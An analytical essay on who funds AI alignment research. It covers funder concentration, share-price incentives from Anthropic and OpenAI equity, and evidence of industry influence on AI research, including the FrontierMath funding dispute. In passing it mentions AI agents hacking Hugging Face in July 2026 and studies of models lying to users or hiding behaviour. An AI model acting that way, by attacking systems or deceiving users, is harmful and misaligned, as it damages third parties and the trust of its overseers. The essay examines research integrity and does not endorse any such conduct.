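A funder's interest (what it gains from a particular answer) is separate from its belief (what it expects the answer to be) and its share (how much of the field it pays for). A company testing its own drug has an obvious interest. The therapy studies are mostly about belief. Kochi's complaint about the Gates Foundation concerned its share, and would apply even if the foundation had no financial stake and no opinion about which malaria research was right.

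A funder's bias distorts the literature more when it funds a larger share of the studies. Suppose 50 percent of studies would be favourable under disinterested funders, but 60 percent are under one other funder. If that funder pays for 5 percent of the studies, 50.5 percent of the literature will be favourable. If it pays for 80 percent, 58 percent will be. The risk ratio is 1.2 in both cases, so the usual comparison between funders would miss the difference. If the funder paid for every study, there would be no others to compare them with.

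A funder's belief can also give the people it pays a personal interest in agreeing with it. The Bundesbank's leaders may have opposed QE sincerely, but an economist who worked for them might still have worried about publishing evidence that QE worked. This worry is less serious when researchers can turn to other employers or funders. When one funder dominates, researchers may avoid a finding that the funder would think foolish, even if they have never been pressured.

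Financial disclosure helps readers see whether a funder stands to profit from the results, but reveals little about what the funder believes or how much of the field's funding it provides. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds much of alignment research, doesn't sell AI models, but readers would still want to know what its staff believe about AI risk and whether researchers who disagree could find funding elsewhere.

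## Who pays for alignment research, and which conclusions would suit each funder?

By the best public count, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. Frontier developers also fund alignment research, mostly by employing researchers, and their shareholders may soon become the field's largest donors. Developers and their shareholders would usually gain if people believed alignment was solved. Philanthropies that fund this work because they fear AI have reasons to favor the conclusion that it is unsolved.

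### The main funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, including Manifund itself, a website where donors fund projects in public. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information. The figures cover AI safety in general, including policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
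|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7.2 | 33 |
| Total | 566.2 | 1,852 |

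Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and its staff usually look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. In 2026 it announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than a quarter of what all the listed funders gave in 2025.

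*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports another grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety research group. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of organisation clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz became its second funder in 2026. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026, but the foundation hadn't published a list of recipients by 1 November. Alignment research will get only part of the money, because the foundation's programme also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on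 young people.

Government funding is harder to add up. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so some of the money in this government-run fund comes from developers and their investors. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on topics such as controlling AI systems and understanding their internal workings. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, which he thinks leaves a lot of room for philanthropy.

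Developers do much of their alignment research themselves. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. Developers' grants to outsiders are small next to Coefficient's. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million, which now seems to be winding down. In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners jointly offered up to $10 million for research on how multiple AI systems behave together.

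### How concentrated is the funding?

Coefficient's $409 million is 72 percent of the $566.2 million in the 2025 column. Economists often summarise this kind of concentration by asking how many funders of equal size would produce it. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the funders' shares of the total:

equivalent number of equal funders = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

With two funders who each pay half, this gives 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. For the 2025 column, the squared shares add up to 0.541, of which Coefficient accounts for 0.522, so the result is 1 / 0.541, or about 1.8. Eight of the listed funders gave money in 2025, but funding was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each paid half.

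The figures in the 2026 column are forecasts. Coefficient's share is 54 percent, and funding is as concentrated as it would be with 3.0 equal funders, which would be a big change in one year. Coefficient's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, and the second-largest entry is the rough estimate for the OpenAI Foundation.

The 2025 figures are also uncertain. Coefficient's total includes $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which can pay for work on risks other than AI. Excluding that money lowers Coefficient's share to 67 percent and raises the equivalent number of funders to 2.1. But Coefficient also makes some grants that don't appear in its public database, so its true total may be higher.

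Manifund also warns that the table may count some money twice, for example when one listed funder gives to another that then makes its own grants, but it doubts that this changes the overall picture. The table leaves out some funders too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made $7.08 million in grants in 2025. Astralis has no figure for that year, but it spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If we add the Future of Life Institute's grants and assume that Astralis spent $30 million in 2025 alone, Coefficient's share is still 68 percent.

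The omission of in-house and government spending is a much larger gap. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $69.8 billion of purchases and leases over 12 months, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If 1 percent of that supported alignment research, that would be about $700 million, more than every funder in the table gave in 2025. So Coefficient's share of all alignment research funding could be far below 72 percent. The 72 percent figure covers only work that depends on philanthropy, including that of many of the outside groups that might check a developer's claims.

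Counting organisations can also exaggerate the number of independent donors. Moskovitz provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million in SFF's main 2026 round, and he also supports Lightcone Commons, a new service that helps donors choose grants. But a fund with few donors can still have many decision-makers. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and it also lets about 40 people approve faster grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. This could preserve some of the variety that a single funder with one set of opinions would lose.

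According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient conceded in an October 2025 post that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". This is to its credit, but it doesn't help a researcher who disagrees with Coefficient and can't find another funder. Kochi's complaint about malaria research would apply here even if every Coefficient grant were sensible.

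### Donations that depend on a developer's share price

Equity-derived funding means donations whose value comes from shares in a frontier developer. Most of these shares were hard to sell until recently, but Anthropic has now listed, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and starting trading the next day. OpenAI hasn't listed. It ruled out doing so in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it has delayed the listing to the first half of 2027.

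Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided when to give or to whom, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

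Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company would add roughly $53 billion by matching their gifts, according to a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites. The company has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into its Public Benefit Fund. Counting all of these, roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

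Much of this money may never reach alignment research. Anthropic has suggested that its fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits, give money directly to groups of people, or help workers who lose out to AI. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for the employees' donations. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

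But the sums are so large that a small part of them could supply much of the field's funding. If the other funders give $1,852 million every year, the amount expected for 2026, Anthropic's shareholders would supply 40 percent of the total by adding about $1,235 million a year. That is only 1.1 percent of the founders' pledge, or 1.6 percent of the employees' pledges and the matching shares.

People who have promised to give their shares away can still have an interest in the price. At the listing price, Anthropic's founders would keep about $28 billion after fulfilling their pledges, or $4 billion each on average. The price also affects how much good they can do with the rest. If bad news about alignment lowered the share price by 10 percent, their pledges would be worth $11.2 billion less, a loss nearly 20 times what all the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025. A sincere altruist could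 care more about that loss than about the personal one.

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the company's votes through a special share, although a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders could therefore both direct the company's business and fund the groups that evaluate its models.

The OpenAI Foundation depends on a share price in a similar way. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, a stake that would be worth about $310 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company is seeking. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the team that makes the foundation's AI safety grants. The foundation is a charity and its trustees can't keep the gains for themselves, but it will have much less to give if OpenAI's value falls.

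Coefficient is in a different position because most of its money comes from Facebook shares. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to KSL. Coefficient also has a rule against keeping shares in the AI companies it invests in. It still has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

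Owning shares in an AI company needn't make a donor favour reassuring conclusions. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, so he stood to gain from its growth, yet his stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Some of these would probably make Anthropic less valuable. But he is only one donor, and he was worried about AI long before he invested, so his example is weak evidence about employees whose wealth comes mostly from a single company.

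### Which answer suits whom?

The table below lists what each type of funder could gain from either answer. These incentives are plausible, but they don't show that any funder has acted on them.

| Type of funder | Gain if alignment is declared solved | Gain if it is declared unsolved | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Faster releases, more customers, a weaker case for restrictions | A stronger case for rules that also bind rivals; a reason to choose a careful developer | Towards "solved", or at least "safe enough to release" |
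| Donors and foundations that hold developers' shares | More valuable shares, and so more to keep or give away | Their safety grants continue to look important | Towards "solved", but probably less than for the developer itself |
| Suppliers and investors, such as Nvidia and Microsoft | More demand for chips and computing, and higher returns | Some demand for computing to use in safety research | Towards "solved" |
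| Philanthropies that fear AI and hold no shares | Credit for funding the solution, and money freed for other causes | A continuing mission, and confirmation of their early warnings | Towards "unsolved", but also towards the methods they funded |
| Governments | Economic growth, and less need for difficult regulation | Larger budgets and powers for safety agencies | Either way, depending on policy and on which agency pays |

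A developer known for safety might benefit most if people believed that AI was dangerous enough to require a careful developer, but that the company's own models were safe enough to buy. A solution to alignment might suit it less, because if anyone could copy the method, the company would lose an advantage over its rivals.

Anthropic's public statements fit this position. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying on the day of the listing that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe. A chief executive who sincerely believed this would say the same, so we can't infer from the statement whether the company's interests have influenced its conclusions. It does show that a newly listed developer wasn't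 trying to persuade investors that alignment was solved.

Grantees can have a stronger interest in the conclusions than their funder does. If alignment were solved, Coefficient could move its AI budget to global health, since it already works on other causes. A nonprofit that does only alignment research would have to close or find a new purpose. But a research group whose method was credited with solving the problem would become famous, so researchers funded by the same philanthropy could benefit from opposite conclusions.

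### The fear that funding will buy reassurance

Critics within effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good, made a version of this argument in March 2026. Effective altruists came to see AI safety as an important cause, and some joined AI companies, which became extremely valuable and made their staff rich. Those staff will now give to the movement's organisations, including ones that evaluate their employers.

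This could lead to a form of industrial selection. If donors, on average, prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic carrying on, then groups that design evaluations for the company's voluntary policies will grow faster than groups that want binding limits on what it builds.

Karnofsky himself has described part of this loop. Transformer quotes him as writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. The company's safety policy requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that owns no shares could still rely on donations from people who own many, and those donations would shrink if the reviewer's findings hurt the share price.

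One objection is that Anthropic's employees are too varied to act as a bloc. The company had about 5,300 employees by November 2026, and some presumably disagree with its policies. The critics reply that donors needn't be unanimous, because colleagues share information, friends, financial advisers and an interest in the same company. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. That suggests a shared culture among some staff, but 30 people are a tiny part of the company. The seven founders' choices seem more important, since their pledges are several times larger than those of all the other employees.

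The critics also offered predictions for the next five years, which makes their argument unusually easy to test.

They expect money from Anthropic's shares to exceed 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. About 1 percent of the founders' pledge each year would be enough, so this could easily happen. The field would then depend on Anthropic's shareholders, but that would not show that its findings had changed.

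A better test is their prediction that organisations which recommend binding constraints on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. But such groups might also grow slowly because donors doubt that campaigning works, or because the law limits how much lobbying a foundation can support. Constraints also differ in how much they would cost a developer. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. A fair test would separate the rules that Anthropic supports from those it opposes, and check whether groups that want the latter have trouble raising money.

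The critics also predict that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds government or other non-industry funding. But METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so that policy alone might explain slow growth. The critics say they would be wrong if, after five years, more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic. This test is hard to meet, because lawmakers could ignore excellent independent research for reasons unrelated to its funding.

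PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, makes a more direct accusation. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient, so it had some reason to leave the complaint out and printed it anyway.)

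The ties between Coefficient and Anthropic make the accusation worth taking seriously, but a rejected group's explanation of its rejection is weak evidence. Coefficient may just think PauseAI's strategy won't work. To test the accusation, someone would have to compare Coefficient's decisions on proposals of similar quality that differed mainly in how much they threatened Anthropic. PauseAI is also a campaign group, so refusing to fund it wouldn't directly bias a research finding, but it could narrow the range of opinion that the researchers Coefficient funds hear.

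Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as the companies. He also said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", which would be an odd view for someone protecting a developer from scrutiny. Coefficient's financial independence makes his claim about its stakes more credible than it would be from a foundation funded by Anthropic shares. Coefficient could become less independent if Anthropic's founders and staff start giving through it. Smith expects it to be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes.

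### The fear that funding will buy alarm

Other critics think existing funding already biases research in the opposite direction. Coefficient began funding AI safety because its staff thought AI might be extremely dangerous, and it then became by far the field's largest funder. A researcher who wants a career in the field therefore has a reason to find problems that Coefficient considers serious. Industrial selection could add to this bias by favouring researchers whose tests tend to reveal danger.

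Coefficient also has a reputation to protect, as central banks do when they study their own policies. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety "look quite prescient" and that the world is now seeing what his colleagues predicted years ago. He may well be right, but a funder that is proud of its warnings won't welcome evidence that they were exaggerated.

The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2023, when several papers warned that language models might help people make biological weapons. Critics pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research. They also objected that some of the experiments had no control group with only ordinary internet access.

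Without a comparison group that uses only a search engine, an experiment can't show how much a model helps people find dangerous instructions, whoever paid for it. Suppose eight teams out of ten find the instructions with the model's help. If seven out of ten would have found them with a search engine, the model has added very little.

The funding doesn't explain why the researchers left the comparison out. They may have been short of time or money, or may have wanted to show quickly that a model would provide the information at all. But someone who already believed in the danger would have been less likely to notice the gap or insist on filling it, so the dispute is a plausible example of how a funder's beliefs could weaken research, though not clear evidence that they did. Many of the papers' critics also had an interest in the answer, because they wanted developers to be free to publish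 their models, and warnings about biological weapons were one of the main arguments against allowing this.

The dispute is also a poor guide to research on whether alignment has been solved. The 2023 papers were about whether people could misuse a model, while alignment research is about whether the model itself will do what its developers and users intend. A funder could therefore overestimate one danger and still be right about the other.

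Developers can also benefit from alarm, so they may not always want reassurance. When a developer warns that a new model is dangerously capable, customers also learn that it is powerful, and costly safety rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. But the benefit seems limited to dangers that a developer can claim to have under control. It is hard to see how a company would gain from evidence that its own products can't be trusted.

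### Could the funders' own interests keep the research honest?

There is a good case that neither fear is very serious. People who believe that misaligned AI could kill everyone, including themselves, have more reason than anyone to avoid wrongly concluding that alignment is solved. Developers need accurate answers too, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product and can harm their customers. Anthropic's explanation for keeping safety research in-house depends on this overlap between the public's interest and its own.

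AI developers differ from tobacco companies because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can often fix it and sell a better model. A cigarette company couldn't make its main product safe, so accurate research on cancer could only hurt it. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. It chose a group that gets most of its funding from Coefficient and had strong reasons to take the incident seriously.

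However, a developer can want to know the truth without wanting to share it. Drug companies also need to know whether their drugs work, since a failed drug wastes money and a harmful one leads to lawsuits. They still left many disappointing antidepressant trials unpublished. OpenAI could hardly have concealed an attack on another company, but it could much more easily withhold a worrying test result that only its staff had seen.

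A developer's need for accurate answers is also strongest for failures that would soon damage its own business, and weaker for those that might appear years later or harm people who aren't customers. Competition weakens this need further. A company that may delay a launch for a month to fix a flaw may be reluctant to fund a study that could show it needs another five years.

The argument about philanthropies has a different weakness. If a funder fears a false "solved" far more than a false "unsolved", it has good protection against the first mistake and very little against the second. A simple calculation shows the problem. Let p be the probability that alignment really is solved, given the evidence. Let A be the cost of declaring it solved when it isn't, and B the cost of declaring it unsolved when it is. Declaring it solved has the lower expected cost when:

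p × B > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + B)

Suppose a philanthropy thinks that wrongly concluding that alignment is solved would be 100 times as bad as wrongly concluding that it isn't. It should then conclude that alignment is solved only if the probability is above 100/101, or about 99 percent. A developer that loses billions from every delay might think the first mistake was only three times as bad, and would need a probability above just 75 percent. If both agreed on every test result, and agreed that the evidence justified a probability of 90 percent, the developer would conclude that alignment was solved and the philanthropy would conclude that it wasn't.

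The philanthropy's high standard is reasonable for deciding whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe. But if a paper applies that standard and says only that alignment "remains unsolved", readers may wrongly conclude that it is probably unsolved. The developer's "solved" could mislead readers just as badly if they took it to mean near certainty. It would help readers more to see the estimated probability that alignment is solved, or at least a clear statement of how much evidence each side required.

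The two kinds of bias also may not cancel out. Developers, who have the best access to their own models, may publish reassuring studies of them, while worried philanthropies may pay for alarming studies of what future systems could do. Because these studies address different questions, someone who read both might still not know whether the model about to be released was safe.

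## What evidence of funder influence exists in AI research?

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of alignment papers by funder. The closest studies, of research on AI and social media, found that industry money or industry ties are associated with different topics, more citations and different choices of AI model. None tested whether papers with industry ties reach conclusions that suit the industry. We therefore don't know whether alignment research has a sponsorship bias like the one in drug research, or in which direction it would run.

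### What companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics that companies and universities choose. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five developers and six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

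Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people are using a product, such as misinformation, medical use and copyright violations. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found mentions of these risks in about 4 percent of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6 percent of university papers (217 of 3,578). They call this severe neglect by the companies, but by this measure universities neglect the same risks nearly as much.

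The gap also depends on the risk. Universities wrote about misinformation in 1.5 percent of their papers, compared with 0.5 percent for companies. Companies wrote more often about false answers and coding errors, in 1.6 percent of their papers compared with 0.8 percent for universities. We would expect this if companies mainly study faults that their customers complain about. The counts are small, though, with only eight company papers on misinformation and 24 on false answers or coding errors. The keyword search was also crude. For example, it counted a paper as medical only if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance.

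Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, so a university paper that Google paid for would count as academic. Their results are therefore evidence that company and academic papers differ in topic, but not clearly evidence of funder influence. They think both commercial motives and worries about catastrophic risks from AI shaped the companies' choice of topics, and their data can't separate the two.

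Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', so companies do not avoid alignment as a topic. They could still favour convenient questions within alignment, but the study's categories are too broad to show whether they do.

Research on social media provides better evidence of a shift away from an inconvenient topic. This field depends on companies for data much as alignment research depends on them for models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, using public records to find authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. An article counted as tied if any author had worked for one of these companies, collaborated with its staff or received its money within the journal's disclosure period of three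 to five years.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the articles into five topics. In three of them, the share of articles with industry ties was about what chance would produce. Ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, which often tests why people share false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms. This pattern resembles food companies' support for exercise research, which also directs attention to what people do and away from the product.

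The companies may have changed what researchers wanted to study, or they may have picked researchers who were already interested in misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell which, and they leave the question of whether the findings are biased to future work.

### Ties that papers don't mention

The same study found industry ties in 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent of the articles gave any sign of them. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties that the journals' policies covered.

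The true share is probably higher. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles, public records had captured only 14 percent of the years in which the editors had company funding. But their definition is broad, and counts an author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee the same as one whose research Meta pays for.

Nobody seems to have counted company affiliations in alignment papers, but there are figures for natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, classified the authors' affiliations in 58,687 papers. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65 percent of them, and in more than a third of the papers from 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg call every such affiliation a conflict of interest. They measured only how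 common these conflicts are, not whether they affect a paper's topic or conclusions. They also note that the field's main association doesn't require authors to declare conflicts at its conferences, and they suggest adding a simple statement or checkbox.

The affiliations listed in an AI policy article can omit its authors' ties to industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses an article by seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them.

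Casper and colleagues want governments to act sooner, so they had a reason to publicise the company ties. These are easy to verify, but it is much harder to tell whether they influenced the article's argument, since plenty of people without such ties hold the same view.

### Who gets cited

Research with company ties also gets more attention. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry-tied articles had roughly twice the impact of independent ones, measured by citations, news coverage, social media and policy documents.

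In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) used acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The median paper had 86 citations if a company had funded it, 44 if it had only other funding, and 10 if it listed no funder. Company-funded papers therefore had about twice as many citations as papers with other funding, but the gap between funded and unfunded papers was proportionally larger.

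Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded ones. They got these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each. The h-index tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation tends to give smaller groups higher percentages, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest.

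They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and interpret this to mean that funding type explains 13.3 percent of the variation in citations. The share explained is actually the square of the correlation, which is under 2 percent. The paper's full title mentions the "greater insularity" of industry-funded papers, meaning that they tend to cite each other. But by the paper's own measure, papers with other funding and papers with no funding each favoured their own group even more.

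The higher citation counts don't show that the conclusions are biased, because companies publish widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, and researchers cite what they use. But the counts matter if the conclusions of company papers and independent papers differ, because readers will then see the companies' conclusions more often.

### Free computing and the choice of model

Companies also support research with credits for their computing services. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, tested whether this support correlates with researchers' choice of AI model. They linked the acknowledgements of 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 to the models each paper used or discussed. Some of these models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Others were closed, and many of those were available only through the developer's own service.

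Papers that acknowledged credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve an open-weight model, from a baseline of about 82 percent. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to involve one. This makes sense because donated hardware can run any model, while researchers can't spend OpenAI's credits on a competitor's models.

The result for credits is fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged them, and some of the difference arises because recipients used larger models, which are more often closed. When Trišović and Sivaloganathan looked only at papers with complete data on the authors' countries, the difference fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

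Public funding alone went with 5.0 points more use of open-weight models, and private funding alone with no clear difference. But the private category combines companies with philanthropies, including Open Philanthropy, so it can't separate the two kinds of funder that matter most for alignment. (Microsoft and Open Philanthropy also helped pay for this study, and OpenAI gave its authors credits, all of which they disclose.)

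This study measured researchers' choice of tools, not their conclusions, but in alignment research the tools can limit which questions researchers can study. They generally need to download a model to study its inner workings in detail or to retrain it freely in search of hidden behaviour. A group that relies on credits for a closed model may only be able to test it from the outside.

### Two disputes involving OpenAI

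Individual episodes can show how a company might influence findings, although neither of these two concerned alignment research.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that developers couldn't train their models on them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 percent, when the previous best was 2.0 percent. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day it unveiled o3.

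In an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor for Epoch AI complained that the people who wrote the benchmark's problems hadn't known about the funding. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many had assumed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back. OpenAI therefore had access to most of the answers to a test on which it reported its own score.

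Epoch AI's defence was that a test like this is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on questions OpenAI hadn't seen, The Decoder reports. (Epoch AI now publishes its larger donations on a page called *Support us*.)

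There is no evidence here that OpenAI cheated, but the funding and secrecy left outsiders unable to check. The 50 unseen questions only partly fix this. A model with a true success rate of 25 percent would score anywhere from about 13 to 37 percent on them by chance. Testing a model on them could easily show that a score of 25 percent should have been 2 percent, but probably not that it should have been 20 percent.

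The second dispute is about what OpenAI publishes. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. The original WIRED report, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relied on four unnamed sources, who claimed that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy and that this had contributed to at least two departures, including Cunningham's.

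OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Briefly's digest of the same report quotes the company saying the team does "rigorous analysis" of AI's economic benefits and disruptions. In a memo the digest also quotes, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon wrote that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that it was an actor in the world as well as a research institution and had to take responsibility for outcomes.

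Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it could still bias what the public sees. If researchers took it to mean that bad news should wait until OpenAI had a solution, good news would come out sooner than bad news even if nobody suppressed a finding. Both sides' claims are hard to verify, since one side relies mostly on anonymous sources and the other on the company's own word. To settle the matter, someone would need a list of every study the team started, like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials.

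### Scores from different test conditions

A developer can also make its model look better by choosing how to run a test. Suppose a model scores 60 percent with standard software and 90 percent with software its developer built for it. Both scores could be accurate, but comparing the 90 percent with a rival's standard score would exaggerate the model's lead. Drug trials have the same problem when they compare a new drug with a badly chosen dose of an old one.

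Readers of AI developers' technical reports often can't tell whether rival models were tested under the same conditions as the developer's own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports that introduced open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other documents, where the test conditions may have been different. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

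### How to test alignment research for sponsorship bias

None of this evidence shows whether a developer's own study of its model is more reassuring than someone else's. Researchers could test this by applying Oostrom's comparison of identical drug pairs to AI. They would collect papers that tested the same model for the same behaviour, such as lying to users, but had different funders. They would compare papers only within each combination of model and behaviour, so a gap in results couldn't arise just because developers had tested safer models.

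The most revealing evidence would come from two developers that had each tested both companies' models. If each developer reported in its papers that its own model was safer, a true difference between the models couldn't explain both results. Heres and colleagues applied the same logic to schizophrenia drugs.

Sorting the papers by funder would be difficult because a single paper can have several kinds of funder. For example, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) acknowledges German and Canadian public funding, three philanthropies including Coefficient Giving, and an institute with corporate sponsors. The researchers would need to decide beforehand how to classify such a paper. One simple rule is to call a paper developer-funded if the tested model's developer provided any money, salaries or free computing, and to analyse separately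 any money from philanthropies worried about AI.

Next, someone would remove the names of authors, funders and models from each paper. Two people would then independently classify its results and its conclusions as reassuring, worrying or unclear. They could use the codebook for scoring alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Under its rules, coders use only the paper and the material it links to, and never infer good practice from an author's reputation. Coders would need anonymized copies of the linked material, however, because the links would reveal who wrote the paper.

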